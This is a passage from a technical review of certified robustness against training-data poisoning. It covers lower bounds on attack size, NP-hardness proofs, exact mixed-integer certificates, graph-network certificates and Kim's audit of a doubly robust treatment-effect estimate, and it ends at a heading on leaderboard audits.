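Every θ gives a valid bound, so the analyst can try many and keep the largest. Suppose the target for the exam is an estimate of exactly 0.50, and the loss is the squared distance. At θ = 0.60, the total loss on the clean scores is lower than at 0.50 by 100 × 0.01 = 1. The loss on an added zero is lower at 0.50 than at 0.60 by 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, and no other score favors 0.50 by more. Reaching the target therefore requires at least 1/0.11 added records, which rounds up to ten. Using θ = 0.51 raises the bound to 19, and θ = 0.501 raises it to 20, which is exactly the number of zeros needed to reach the target.

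Suya and colleagues computed the bound for the models that their attack had actually produced, comparing each with the intermediate models from the loop.

| Data and goal (support vector machine) | Lower bound | Records the attack added | Bound as a share of records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first group | 1,667 | 1,866 | 89% |
| Adult, second group | 1,831 | 2,097 | 87% |
| Adult, third group | 1,863 | 2,163 | 86% |
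| MNIST-1-7, 5% error | 874 | 1,737 | 50% |
| MNIST-1-7, 10% error | 3,850 | 5,458 | 71% |
| MNIST-1-7, 15% error | 4,904 | 6,192 | 79% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 15 | 32 | 47% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 45 | 89 | 51% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 83 | 169 | 49% |

On Adult, no attack could have produced the same models with many fewer records. On the image data, the attack used up to about twice as many records as the bound requires. Either the attack used more records than it needed or the bound is loose, and the figures do not show which.

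These gaps are much smaller than those of most certificates, but the bound is for an easier problem. It is a lower bound on the number of records an adversary needs to produce one specific model, and many other models may make the same mistake. If the exam target is 0.45, the bound rises to 34 records, but 21 zeros are enough for a fail because any estimate below 0.50 fails. To turn the bound into a certificate, an analyst would have to show that every model that flips the decision requires more records than the budget allows. Suya and colleagues extend the bound to models close to the target, but this covers only some of the models that flip the decision.

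They report no bound for logistic regression because they could only approximate the largest loss difference. A search that misses the true maximum makes the denominator too small and the lower bound too high, which could make the bound invalid.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study an adversary who can change only training labels and wants one input, the target, to receive a chosen label. The adversary knows that the learner will produce a linear classifier but does not know how. The researchers define the robustness of the dataset as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the target the chosen label. This number equals the fewest errors that any linear classifier that gives the target the chosen label can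 make on the original data.

They prove that deciding whether robustness is below a given number is NP-complete. A proposed set of label changes is easy to check, but an efficient method that always found the answer would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known efficient method. The proof uses one of these, the problem of deciding whether a network has a vertex cover below a given size. A vertex cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link.

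In the dataset built from a network, each record has one coordinate per point in the network, plus an extra coordinate. A classifier assigns a weight to each coordinate and labels a record positive if the weights of its nonzero coordinates sum to zero or more.

- For each point, add a record with a 1 in that point's coordinate and zeros elsewhere, labelled negative.
- For each link, add a record with a 1 in the coordinates of its two ends and in the extra coordinate, labelled positive.
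- The target has a 1 only in the extra coordinate, and the adversary wants it labelled negative.

The target is negative only if the extra weight is negative. A link's record can then be positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, which makes that point's own record positive too. The adversary therefore has to change the label of at least one end of every link, so the changed points form a vertex cover. Changing the label of a link's record instead doesn't reduce the number of changes, because changing the label of one of its ends would work as well. Conversely, changing the labels of the points in any vertex cover succeeds, because weights of 3 for those points, −1 for the other points and −1 for the extra coordinate give each link's record a sum of at least 1. The smallest cover of a triangle has two points, so the adversary has to change two labels.

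Gupta and colleagues also allow a classifier to add a constant, called the bias, but they overlook it in one step of their proof. With a bias of −2 and all weights equal to 1, a classifier labels a record positive if at least two of its coordinates are 1. This classifier fits all the original labels and makes the target negative, so the adversary would not need to change any label. A small change repairs the proof: adding n all-zero records with positive labels, where n is the number of points in the network. Changing fewer than n labels leaves at least one of these records positive, so the bias cannot be negative, and the rest of the argument then works.

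The theorem implies that a sound and complete certifier that was fast on every dataset would also solve the vertex-cover problem efficiently. Vertex cover is NP-complete, and most computer scientists doubt that NP-complete problems can be solved efficiently. If they can't, any sound certifier that is fast on every dataset must miss some robust cases. However, NP-completeness describes the hardest datasets, and many real ones may be easy.

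The theorem concerns label changes, but the same dataset shows that insertion can be equally hard for a learner that chooses the linear classifier with the fewest training errors. On the original data, this learner makes no errors and labels the target positive. Any classifier that labels the target negative makes at least c errors, where c is the size of the smallest vertex cover. One added record can reduce the difference in errors by at most one, and a copy of the target with a negative label reduces it by exactly one. The critical budget is therefore c or c + 1, depending on how the learner breaks ties, and calculating it is as hard as finding the smallest cover. But minimising training errors is itself intractable in general, so this argument does not apply to learners that are quick to refit, such as support vector machines.

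### Bounds from both sides on 15 datasets

Since exact robustness takes too long to compute for large datasets, Gupta and colleagues compute lower and upper bounds on it. For the lower bound, they split the training data at random into parts. For each part, they solve a mixed-integer programme (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) to find the fewest errors a linear classifier can make while giving the target the chosen label. The sum of these minimums cannot exceed the true robustness, because any such classifier for the whole dataset makes at least the minimum number of errors in each part.

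The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the target with the chosen label, training an ordinary classifier, and counting its errors on the original data. Changing the labels of the misclassified records produces a dataset that this classifier fits perfectly. The table gives averages over all the test inputs in each dataset. The last column shows how often retraining on the changed labels gave the target the chosen label. BOW and BERT are two ways of turning text into numbers.

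| Dataset | Features | Training records | Lower bound | Upper bound | Success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 16 | 1,335 | 0.68 | 38 | 55% |
| Digits | 16 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 11 | 17% |
| SST (BOW) | 300 | 6,920 | 0.96 | 1,758 | 99% |
| SST (BERT) | 768 | 6,920 | 0.00 | 1,142 | 97% |
| Emo (BOW) | 300 | 9,025 | 0.00 | 1,559 | 99% |
| Speech (BOW) | 300 | 9,632 | 0.49 | 1,072 | 61% |
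| Speech (BERT) | 768 | 9,632 | 0.10 | 891 | 54% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 10,800 | 0.01 | 1,390 | 98% |
| Loan | 18 | 11,200 | 111.21 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Emo (BERT) | 768 | 11,678 | 560.45 | 2,153 | 97% |
| Essays (BOW) | 300 | 11,678 | 0.00 | 496 | 21% |
| Essays (BERT) | 768 | 11,678 | 0.00 | 351 | 22% |
| Tweet (BOW) | 300 | 18,000 | 7.70 | 4,256 | 100% |
| Tweet (BERT) | 768 | 18,000 | 0.32 | 3,795 | 99% |
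| Census income | 41 | 80,136 | 87.19 | 2,542 | 33% |

The average lower bound exceeds one label change on only four datasets. The narrowest gap, a factor of about four, is for Emo with BERT features. That row may contain an error, because its record count matches Essays and not the other Emo row. The next narrowest gaps are a factor of 29 for census income and 32 for Loan. The lower bound also varies widely around its average. For census income, it was zero for most test inputs but above 500 for 5% of them.

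Splitting the data weakens the lower bound because each part can use a different classifier. If a part has no more records than features, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels in it, so the part adds nothing to the bound. This probably explains why all four averages of 0.00 come from datasets with 300 or 768 features.

The upper bound proves only that a suitable classifier exists, and the learner may choose another one. On the digits data, 17% of these sets of label changes were successful attacks, meaning that retraining gave the chosen label. An influence-function search by Yang, Xu and Yu succeeded 4% of the time on the same data, which again shows how much a first-order search can miss.

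The lower bound is not a certificate for an ordinary learner either. Suppose 100 training records have the same features as the target, and 60 are positive and 40 negative. Any classifier that labels the target negative makes 60 errors, so robustness by this definition is 60. But a learner that minimises errors labels the target negative after only 11 label changes. The definition counts all the labels that the new classifier fails to fit, including those an ordinary learner would get wrong. The same effect probably explains the results on SST, a set of film-review sentences, with bag-of-words features. The influence-function search changed 67 labels on average and succeeded 61% of the time, although the upper bound on robustness averaged 1,758.

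### One optimisation problem for the attack and the certificate

The exact method that Sosnin and colleagues published in February 2026 encodes the adversary's changes, every gradient step and the trained model's predictions on test inputs in a mixed-integer programme. A binary variable for each training record indicates whether the adversary has changed it, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the budget. Other binary variables indicate whether a record's hinge loss is zero at each step. Some constraints multiply two variables together because a gradient depends on both the data and the current parameters.

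Solvers for such problems first allow fractions where the real problem requires whole numbers, which gives an upper limit on the damage. They then split the problem into cases and bound each one. Suppose an adversary can add up to ten records and must move an estimate by 0.08 to flip the decision. One available bundle has six records and moves the estimate by 0.06, and another has five and moves it by 0.05. If the adversary could add fractions of a bundle, ten records would move the estimate by 0.10, so this first limit does not certify the decision. The solver then splits the problem by whether the adversary adds the bundle of five. Without it, the estimate can move by at most 0.06. With it, the limit is still 0.10 because there is room for five sixths of the other bundle. The solver splits this case again, and because the whole bundle of six does not fit, the movement is only 0.05. The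 overall limit is now 0.06, below the required 0.08, which certifies the decision.

As it runs, the solver keeps the best solution found so far and a limit on how good any solution can be, called the dual bound. Every feasible solution is an attack, and every dual bound yields a certificate, even if the solver stops early. When the best solution's value equals the dual bound, that solution is the worst possible attack and the certificate is exact. Existing attacks can provide starting solutions, and existing certificates can provide variable bounds that tighten the relaxation.

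Sosnin and colleagues demonstrated the method on three small datasets: Iris, with 80 training records, Diabetes, with 320, and half-moons, with 100. Every model was a single linear layer, with nine features for half-moons, and they gave the solver at most one hour per problem. On half-moons, the adversary could change training labels to reduce accuracy on 40 test points. The solver proved its solution optimal only when the adversary could change fewer than six labels. There are about 79 million ways to change up to five of 100 labels, and allowing a sixth adds 1.2 billion. For budgets of six or more changes, the solver still produced a valid certificate, but the worst attack remained unknown.

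How hard a problem is depends on more than the budget. On the Diabetes dataset, the method found an optimal attack on a linear regression, which shifted 50 outcomes by up to 0.5 and made the training loss oscillate instead of settling. Squared loss may make the problem easier because it does not need the yes/no variables that hinge loss requires.

In an experiment on Iris where an adversary could replace eight records, tighter limits on the variables brought the dual bound down faster but barely helped the solver find attacks. A separate search that swapped changed and unchanged records and retrained the model each time found strong attacks quickly. Combining the tighter limits with this search greatly reduced the time needed to prove optimality.

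In all these experiments, the earlier relaxation methods, including Abstract Gradient Training, certified an accuracy of 0%. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, in which a few changed records make up a large share of each batch. The exact method succeeded, but only on problems far smaller than those the less computationally demanding relaxation methods were designed for.

Like those from Abstract Gradient Training, the certificates hold for one random seed and one order of the data. They cover modified or replaced records but not added ones. Covering added records would require binary variables for those records and the same conditions on batches as Abstract Gradient Training.

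### Exact certificates for graph networks

A graph neural network predicts labels for the nodes of a network from their features and links, such as the topics of papers in a citation network where only a few papers have labels. With few labels, an exact calculation is more feasible, but each label matters more. On a friendship network from a karate club, changing one label can reduce the accuracy of a standard graph neural network by 50%.

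*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) avoids encoding every training step by considering infinitely wide networks. As a network's layers become wider, its training approaches that of a simpler model described by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in the parameters. With the hinge loss and suitable regularisation, an infinitely wide network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel.

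Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes its solutions exactly. Sabanayagam and colleagues replace the training problem with these conditions, which turns the two-level problem into a single mixed-integer programme. Yes/no variables can represent the products of variables and either-or choices in the conditions without approximation, and a two-class problem needs three of them per labelled point. If the adversary's best solution leaves the target's label unchanged, the prediction is certified, and otherwise the solution is an attack.

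They tested the method on a two-class version of Cora-ML, a citation network, with 20 labelled papers. With one label changed, 79.1% of test papers were both correctly classified and certified for the most robust graph neural network, and 52.8% for the least robust. For a model that ignored the links, the figure was 22.7%. Because the certificates are exact, these differences reflect the models and not the looseness of a bound. There are 1,350 ways to change one to three of the 20 labels, so an analyst could also check every case by refitting the support vector machine each time.

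A second version of the programme finds the single set of label changes that alters the most predictions. With four changed labels, an adversary could flip any one prediction on Cora-ML, so the first version certified none of them. But even the worst single set of four changes left more than 40% of predictions unchanged. Increasing the budget from four changes to five did not reduce this share for a standard graph network. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on other datasets and do not know their cause.

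For problems with more than two classes, they also developed a faster, incomplete method that considers each class separately. On Citeseer, another citation network, it came very close to the exact result. With 1% of labels changed, it certified 34.7% of papers for one type of network, compared with 35.3% for the exact method. They suggest that the best attack usually changes labels from the predicted class to the runner-up, so the adversary gains little from attacking the other classes independently. A relaxation can therefore be nearly exact if it keeps the part of the problem that matters most to the adversary.

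All these results are exact only for infinitely wide networks. With high probability, a real network's output differs from the support vector machine's by at most order (ln w)/√w, where w is the width of the network's narrowest layer. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that the certificate becomes incomplete at finite width, but it may also become unsound. If the worst attack leaves the support vector machine's score 0.02 above the threshold and the real network's score can differ by 0.05, the attack might succeed on the real network. An analyst could restore soundness by requiring a margin larger than the possible difference, but cannot calculate that difference for a particular network because the constants in the bound are unknown.

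The method is also limited to small problems. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes it as tractable only for two-class problems with 20 to 40 labels in total, although Sabanayagam and colleagues solved the Citeseer problem exactly with more than two classes. The 2026 work instead partitions the labels and handles far larger networks. On the two-class Cora-ML data, it certified about as many correct predictions as the exact method with 5% of labels changed, and more with 10%. The earlier certificates are still exact, but they give the true robustness of one model, and a learner designed to withstand changed labels can be more robust.

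## A treatment-effect estimate audited three ways

Exact answers, approximations and certificates usually come from separate studies of different models, so they are hard to compare. Kwangho Kim's study of July 2026 applies all three to one treatment-effect estimate. If the analyst keeps the fitted models fixed, the worst insertion can be calculated exactly. Most analysts would refit the models, which leaves them with an approximation that is accurate for single records and a certificate that is valid but about 10,000 times too large in the most favourable setting Kim tested.

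### Why some records count for so much

The average treatment effect is the difference between the mean outcome if everyone received a treatment and the mean outcome if nobody did. In observational data, people who receive a treatment differ from those who don't. Analysts adjust for this with two kinds of fitted model. Outcome models predict a person's outcome with treatment, μ₁(x), and without it, μ₀(x), from covariates x such as age and sex. A propensity model estimates the probability e(x) that a person with those covariates receives the treatment.

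The augmented inverse-probability-weighted estimate combines them. A record with outcome y and treatment a (1 if treated, 0 if not) has the score

φ = μ₁(x) − μ₀(x) + [a/e(x)]·[y − μ₁(x)] − [(1 − a)/(1 − e(x))]·[y − μ₀(x)],

and the estimate is the average score. The first two terms are the person's predicted effect, and the others correct the predictions using the observed outcome. As Zhang, Lüdtke and Robitzsch (2026), in *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches for estimating average treatment effects*, explain, the method is doubly robust. It gives an unbiased estimate if either the outcome models or the propensity model is right, provided that the covariates include everything that affects both treatment and outcome.

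Dividing by a small propensity gives a record a large weight. A treated person with a propensity of 0.02 has a weight of 50, because they stand in for about 49 similar people who went untreated. If the predicted effect is 2 and the person's outcome is 2 above its prediction, the score is 2 + 50 × 2 = 102. With a propensity of 0.5, the score would be 6. Adding the record that scores 102 to 1,000 others whose scores average 2 moves the estimate by 0.1, while adding the one that scores 6 moves it by 0.004.

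Weights become extreme when overlap is poor, meaning that some kinds of people almost always or almost never receive the treatment. *Comment* (Robins, Sued and colleagues, 2007) describes a simulated sample of 1,000 in which one record had a fitted probability below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been yes/no and this record a yes, simple weighting would have put the population mean above 17, although the mean of a yes/no variable cannot exceed 1.

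### The catalog and its nested limits

Kim limits the adversary to a finite set of candidate records. Each covariate profile in the data produces four candidates, two treated and two untreated, and the adversary may use only one of them. Each candidate's outcome is the model's prediction plus either the 1st or the 99th percentile of the prediction errors in its treatment group. A candidate therefore looks like a real participant whose outcome was unusually low or high but not unprecedented.

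The analyst can also limit how many records come from one contributor, one site or the whole network. These limits are nested, because each profile belongs to one contributor and each contributor to one site. For example, the analyst might allow one record per contributor, four per site and 32 in total.

### The exact answer when the fitted models stay fixed

If the analyst keeps the fitted models, added records do not change the existing scores. Let ψ be the current estimate from n records, and let a candidate's gain be the distance from ψ to its score in the direction the adversary wants. After k additions the estimate is (nψ + the sum of the added scores)/(n + k), so

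movement = (sum of the k gains)/(n + k).

For a given k, the worst insertion is the feasible set of k records with the largest total gain. Kim proves that a greedy scan finds it. The analyst sorts the candidates from largest gain to smallest and accepts each one that does not break a limit. For every k, the first k accepted records are the worst set of that size, so one scan gives the whole curve. The opposite direction requires a separate scan.

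Suppose 100 records give an estimate of 0.65, and an adversary wants to make it negative. Site A has candidate records with gains of 30, 24 and 18, and site B has two with gains of 10 and 0.2. The analyst accepts at most two new records from site A, so the scan skips the one with a gain of 18.

| Records added | Total gain, at most two from site A | Movement | Total gain, no site limit | Movement |
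|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.297 | 30 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 54 | 0.529 | 54 | 0.529 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.621 | 72 | 0.699 |
| 4 | 64.2 | 0.617 | 82 | 0.788 |
| 5 | – | – | 82.2 | 0.783 |

Three added records flip the decision if there is no site limit. With the limit, the movement peaks at 0.621 and no feasible set of records can flip the decision. Adding a fourth record would only weaken the attack.

The proof uses an exchange argument. Suppose some worst set of k records lacks a record e that the scan accepted. We add e and remove another record. If adding e would exceed a limit, we consider the smallest full group G that contains e. G must also contain a record j of the worst set that the scan had not accepted before e. Replacing j with e breaks no limit, because any other group that contains e either contains G, and so j as well, or lies inside G and is not full. The scan reached e before j,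 so e's gain is at least as large as j's and the adversary loses nothing by the exchange. Repeating the exchange turns the worst set into the set the scan chose.

Mathematicians call this structure a laminar matroid, and *Laminar Matroids* (2016) describes the general theory. The result fails if the limits cross, and a harder search is then needed. Suppose the analyst accepts at most one record per site and one per month. A candidate from site 1 in January has a gain of 10, one from site 1 in February has 9, and one from site 2 in January has 9. The scan takes the 10 and must then reject the other two, but the two 9s are feasible together and total 18.

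Kim checked the theorem by listing every feasible subset of two small catalogs, one with five candidates and one with seven. The scan matched the true optimum each time. The method is therefore sound and complete for fixed models.

### The first-order effect of refitting

A record whose score equals the current estimate has a gain of zero, but it can still move the estimate once the analyst refits the models, because refitting changes everyone's score. The exact result is therefore not a certificate for a pipeline that refits. Kim's total influence adds a first-order estimate of the missing effect to the record's own contribution:

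total influence = φ(z) − ψ + qᵀH⁻¹U(z).

Here U(z) is the new record's pull on the fitted models' parameters, H⁻¹ converts that pull into a parameter shift, and q is the average change in the existing scores per unit of shift. Dividing by n + 1 gives the predicted change from adding one copy of z. *Data poisoning attacks on off-policy policy evaluation methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2022) had already used influence functions to attack a related kind of estimate, which uses past records to predict how well a different decision policy would perform.

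Kim compared predictions with actual refits for 337 single additions to 20 simulated datasets. The fixed-model calculation had a root mean squared error of 0.00563. Total influence reduced this by 29.9%, to 0.00395, and raised the correlation with the actual movement from 0.990 to 0.999. At that correlation, scatter can account for at most about a sixth of the remaining squared error, so most of it must be consistent over- or underprediction, which matters little for ranking records. In a separate check on the most damaging candidate, total influence overstated the movement by 5.8%.

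For several records, Kim adds up their total influences, divides by n + k and runs the same greedy scan. This ignores interactions between records, so Kim uses it only to choose which ones to add, then adds them and refits the models to measure how far the estimate actually moves.

### A certificate for the refitted estimate

The certificate starts from the fixed-model movement and adds the most that refitting could contribute. At the current fit, the existing records' pulls on the parameters cancel, so after k additions the average pull is at most kB/(n + k), where B is the strongest pull of any record in the catalog.

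How far this moves the parameters depends on the curvature of the loss that the models minimise. If the curvature is at least λ in every direction, the slope of the loss rises by at least λ for each unit of distance from its minimum. The new minimum is therefore at most kB/[(n + k)λ] from the old one. If no record's score can change by more than L per unit of parameter change, the average score changes by at most L times this distance. Adding the two parts gives

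movement after refitting ≤ fixed-model movement + [k/(n + k)] × L × B/λ.

The maximum of the right-hand side over all k up to the budget is a valid U(m). Kim states that a value too large to certify the decision does not prove that an attack exists.

A finite L requires a cap on the weights. In a logistic propensity model, the weight 1/e(x) changes at a rate of 1/e(x) − 1 as the model's linear predictor changes, and this rate has no limit as the propensity approaches zero. If the analyst replaces every weight above M with M, the rate is at most M − 1. With linear outcome models whose predictions stay within the observed range of outcomes, Kim derives

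L = R × √[(M − 1)²Y² + 2C²],

where R is the length of the longest covariate vector, Y is the range of the outcomes, and C is the larger of 1 and M − 1. The certificate then applies to the capped estimate, and the analyst has to measure the required movement from that estimate too. Kim suggests choosing the largest cap that certifies the decision, since a looser cap changes the original analysis less, and holding it fixed when records are added.

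When λ is positive, the loss is called strongly convex. Without strong convexity, the loss may be almost flat in some direction, and a single record could move the minimum very far. A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared parameters to the loss, guarantees a minimum curvature in every direction it covers. Analysts often leave the intercept out of the penalty and must then prove separately that the data supply enough curvature in that direction. Random forests and other flexible learners have no such λ, so the certificate does not cover them.

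### What attacks achieved in simulations

For the main simulations, Kim drew datasets of 1,500 records with eight covariates and a true effect of 0.5, and varied how strongly the covariates determined treatment. With good overlap, a person whose first covariate is two standard deviations above average and whose other covariates are average has a 23% chance of going untreated. An untreated record with this profile therefore has a weight of about 4. The weight is 12 with moderate overlap and 56 with poor overlap.

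The table gives the median reduction in the estimate across 60 datasets when an adversary adds 15 records, or 1%, and the analyst refits the models.

| Fitted models | Good overlap | Moderate overlap | Poor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the right form | 0.113 | 0.413 | 1.761 |
| Outcome models of the wrong form | 0.168 | 0.578 | 2.477 |
| Propensity model of the wrong form | 0.097 | 0.256 | 0.736 |
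| Both right, 15 random plausible records | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

With moderate overlap, 15 added records removed most of the estimated effect, and with poor overlap they made it large and negative. Double robustness did not prevent this, because it concerns bias when the records are an honest sample and does not limit how far deliberately chosen records can move the estimate. The estimate moved less when the propensity model had the wrong form, probably because that model missed an interaction between covariates and so produced less extreme weights. An analyst who tested the estimate only with random additions would not have found the problem.

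Adding copies of the single worst record was a good attack only at small budgets. With moderate overlap and a 0.5% budget, copies moved the estimate by 0.368, and records spread over different profiles moved it by 0.352. At 5%, the spread-out records moved it by 0.507 but the copies by only 0.247, so an adversary limited to copies would do better to stop at 0.5%. When many treated copies of one unusual profile are added, the propensity model predicts a higher probability of treatment for that profile, which lowers the copies' weights. The outcome model's predictions also move towards the copies' outcome, which shrinks their prediction errors.

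Refitting also explains why the exact fixed-model movement was so much larger than the real one. The fixed-model movement rose from 0.569 to 2.248 over the same range of budgets. In this simulation, an analyst who refits but reports only the fixed-model figure would greatly overstate the danger, though the error may not always be in this direction.

### Capping weights and limiting sources

Capping the weights removed most of the damage when overlap was poor. The table gives root mean squared errors for a true effect of 0.5 and a 2% budget, and the movement in the estimate predicted from total influence. Each attack was the strongest the search found against that cap.

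| Overlap | Weight cap | Error without attack | Error under attack | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | none | 0.053 | 0.184 | 0.287 |
| Good | 3 | 0.052 | 0.142 | 0.152 |
| Moderate | none | 0.059 | 0.451 | 1.421 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.058 | 0.166 | 0.225 |
| Poor | none | 0.070 | 1.369 | 8.797 |
| Poor | 3 | 0.062 | 0.225 | 0.326 |

Caps of 20, 10 and 5 gave intermediate errors of 0.576, 0.390 and 0.266 with poor overlap. A cap of 3 lowered the error even without an attack, but both models had the right form in these simulations. Capping generally reduces variance but adds bias, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the bias remains in large samples, where there is little variance left to reduce. They add that capping may undermine double robustness.

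The last column shows that a first-order prediction can fail badly for 30 records. With poor overlap and no cap, the predicted error was more than six times the error that the attack caused. Total influence accounts for how refitting changes the existing scores but not for the change in the added records' own scores, which is second-order. That change is large when the added records have huge weights, because refitting reduces those weights. Total influence still ranked the settings well. Across 18 combinations of overlap and cap, a summary that combined it with the standard error had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the error under attack.

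To test source limits, Kim simulated 40 networks of eight sites, with 20 contributors per site and ten records per contributor. Overlap was worst in a few sources. Kim tested each policy with the attacks found under all four policies, excluding any it did not allow, so that a policy would not look safe just because its search had started badly. The table gives medians for a budget of 5%, or 80 records.

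| Limits in addition to one record per profile | Fixed-model movement | Movement after refitting | Largest site's share of the attack | Most records from one contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.47 | 0.605 | 36.9% | 5 |
| 32 in total | 2.62 | 0.578 | 20.3% | 3 |
| 4 per site, 32 in total | 1.84 | 0.558 | 12.5% | 3 |
| 1 per contributor, 4 per site, 32 in total | 1.79 | 0.552 | 12.5% | 1 |

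With fixed models, the strictest policy cut the worst-case movement by 60%, but after refitting the reduction was only 8.8%. Allowing 32 records instead of 80 barely helped, because refitting had already removed most of the effect of the other 48. An analyst who chose a policy from the exact calculation alone would expect far more protection than the policy provides. The limits did stop any single site or contributor from dominating the attack, which may matter if an adversary can compromise only a few accounts.

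### Why the bound is so loose

Kim compared the certificate with 750 attacks, one on each of 50 datasets for every combination of three levels of overlap and five caps. No attack moved the estimate by more than the bound. The bound was closest to the attacks' effect with poor overlap and a cap of 3, where the median ratio of the bound to the movement was about 10,900. The lack of violations is therefore only weak evidence that the constants are right, since a bound 1,000 times smaller would still have exceeded the movement from a typical attack.

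In that most favourable setting, the errors in the table imply that the estimate moved by about 0.2, so the bound was about 2,200, compared with an effect of 0.5. The bound would still be about 75 for one added record, so the certified budget is zero. A typical attack with 30 records does not reverse the sign, so every budget from one record to at least 30 is undecided.

Rough values for the constants give a figure of this size. Among 1,500 records with eight standard normal covariates and an intercept, the longest covariate vector has length about 5. If the outcomes span about 8 units, a cap of 3 gives L = 5 × √(4 × 64 + 2 × 4), or about 81. The strongest pull B is about 10, and Kim's ridge penalty sets λ to 0.01. With 30 added records, the refitting term is 0.0196 × 81 × 10/0.01, or about 1,600.

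Most of the looseness must come from the bound rather than from weak attacks. With a cap of 3 and outcomes that span 8 units, every score lies between −24 and 24, so no dataset could move the estimate by more than 48. The bound is about 45 times this limit.

The bound divides by the curvature, and using only the penalty of 0.01 is very pessimistic because the data add curvature too. With standardised covariates, good overlap and half the records in each treatment group, the outcome models' loss has a curvature of around 0.5, which is 50 times the penalty. For squared-error losses, adding records can only add to the total curvature, so an analyst could safely use a measured value after allowing for the larger record count in the denominator. This is harder for the propensity model, whose curvature depends on the parameters and falls when overlap is poor. Even a fiftyfold improvement would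 leave the bound about 200 times too large.

The constant L ignores a cancellation that double robustness depends on. If the prediction μ₁(x) rises by one unit, an untreated person's score rises by 1, and a treated person's score changes by 1 − 1/e(x), which is −4 when the propensity is 0.2. Among five people with that propensity, four are typically untreated and one is treated, so the changes sum to 4 − 4 = 0. If the propensity model is right and no weight reaches the cap, errors in the outcome model therefore have almost no first-order effect on the average. The bound assumes that every score changes by the largest possible amount in the same direction. It also assumes that every added record shifts the estimate as far as possible in the same direction, although records from different profiles partly offset one another.

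*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) found a similar pattern when bounding the error left by an approximate method for deleting training records. Its worst-case bounds were several orders of magnitude above bounds calculated from the data, which were still well above the true value. Calculating the constants in Kim's bound from the data would therefore probably improve it a great deal but not close the gap. Kim suggests that reachable-parameter methods, such as Sosnin and colleagues' enclosure, might tighten the bound.

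### Quitting smoking and weight gain

Kim also ran attacks on two public datasets. One was a benchmark that combines real covariates for 4,802 people with simulated treatments and outcomes. Across ten versions of it, adding 0.5%, 1% and 2% of records lowered the estimate by a median of 0.263, 0.415 and 0.647, respectively. Adding only copies of one record lowered it by just 0.242 at 2%.

The other dataset was real and came from an American health survey that followed smokers from 1971 to 1982. Researchers use it to estimate how much weight people gain because they quit. Kim took the data from the software package causallib, whose documentation, *NHEFS Dataset*, describes 1,566 participants with a recorded final weight. In a simple comparison, quitters gained 2.54 kg more than the others, and weighting by propensity raises the difference to 3.52 kg. Kim's doubly robust estimate was 3.40 kg,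 with a standard error of 0.44 kg.

Adding 16 records lowered this estimate by 1.34 kg in one attack and raised it by 1.48 kg in another. Both shifts are more than three standard errors, and both are larger than the change from adjusting for age, smoking history and the other covariates. On average, each record in the downward attack had the effect of a score about 133 kg below the estimate. A weighted prediction error can be that large, even though no participant's weight changes by nearly that much.

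| Records added | Downward | Upward | Downward, weight cap of 5 | Upward, weight cap of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.86 kg | 0.95 kg | 0.67 kg | 0.68 kg |
| 1% | 1.34 kg | 1.48 kg | 1.12 kg | 1.21 kg |
| 2% | 2.02 kg | 2.22 kg | 1.88 kg | 1.88 kg |

The cap barely changed the estimate, which became 3.42 kg, and did not reduce the movement much. Extreme weights therefore explain only part of the sensitivity here.

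The number of added records needed to flip the decision depends on what is being decided. The downward attack with a 5% budget, or about 78 records, left an estimate of 0.04 kg, so the sign did not change. This does not certify that 78 records cannot reverse the sign, and a few more records or a slightly better search probably would. If the decision is whether the effect is statistically significant, the estimate must fall by 3.40 − 1.96 × 0.44, or about 2.54 kg. An attack with about 31 records falls short of this, while one with 78 exceeds it. This calculation keeps the standard error at its original value, but adding extreme records would probably increase it, so fewer records may be enough.

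These results describe what future additions could do, and Kim stresses that they do not suggest anyone manipulated the survey. *Stress-Testing Causal Claims via Cardinality Repairs* (2025) instead examines how many existing records an analyst would have to remove to change an effect.

### What the catalog leaves out

Every profile in the catalog belongs to someone already in the data. A real adversary might invent a new combination of covariates for which the fitted propensity is even closer to 0 or 1, or report an outcome below the 1st percentile or above the 99th. The exact result and the certificate do not cover such records, and an attack using them could do more damage than any in the tables.

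The catalog may also contain records that no data manager would accept. Kim computes percentiles of the prediction errors across a whole treatment group, so a candidate in the smoking data might combine the profile of a very light person with a weight loss that only a heavy person could survive. Removing such candidates could lower the worst-case movement. Kim recommends building better catalogs with contributor logs, data-acceptance rules and subject knowledge, and finalizing the catalog and its limits before the audit.

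Even when Kim refits the models, the means and standard deviations used to standardise the covariates stay fixed at their values from the original sample, as does the allowed range of outcomes. The bound does not cover a pipeline that recalculates them after new records arrive. Genuine records can also move the estimate. If a hospital that treats a different kind of patient joins a network, the average effect in the enlarged population may change, and the audit cannot distinguish this from poisoning.

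## Audits of published regressions and of language-model rankings

Most audits of published results measure how few of the existing records an analyst would have to drop to overturn the conclusion. Economists have audited well-known trials this way, and researchers have recently done the same for the public leaderboards that rank language models. Searches have overturned many of these results by dropping less than 1% of the data. Certificates also exist for linear regression, and on real data they come within a factor of four of the best known attacks, far closer than Kim's bound for a treatment effect.

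### Finding the records that decide a result

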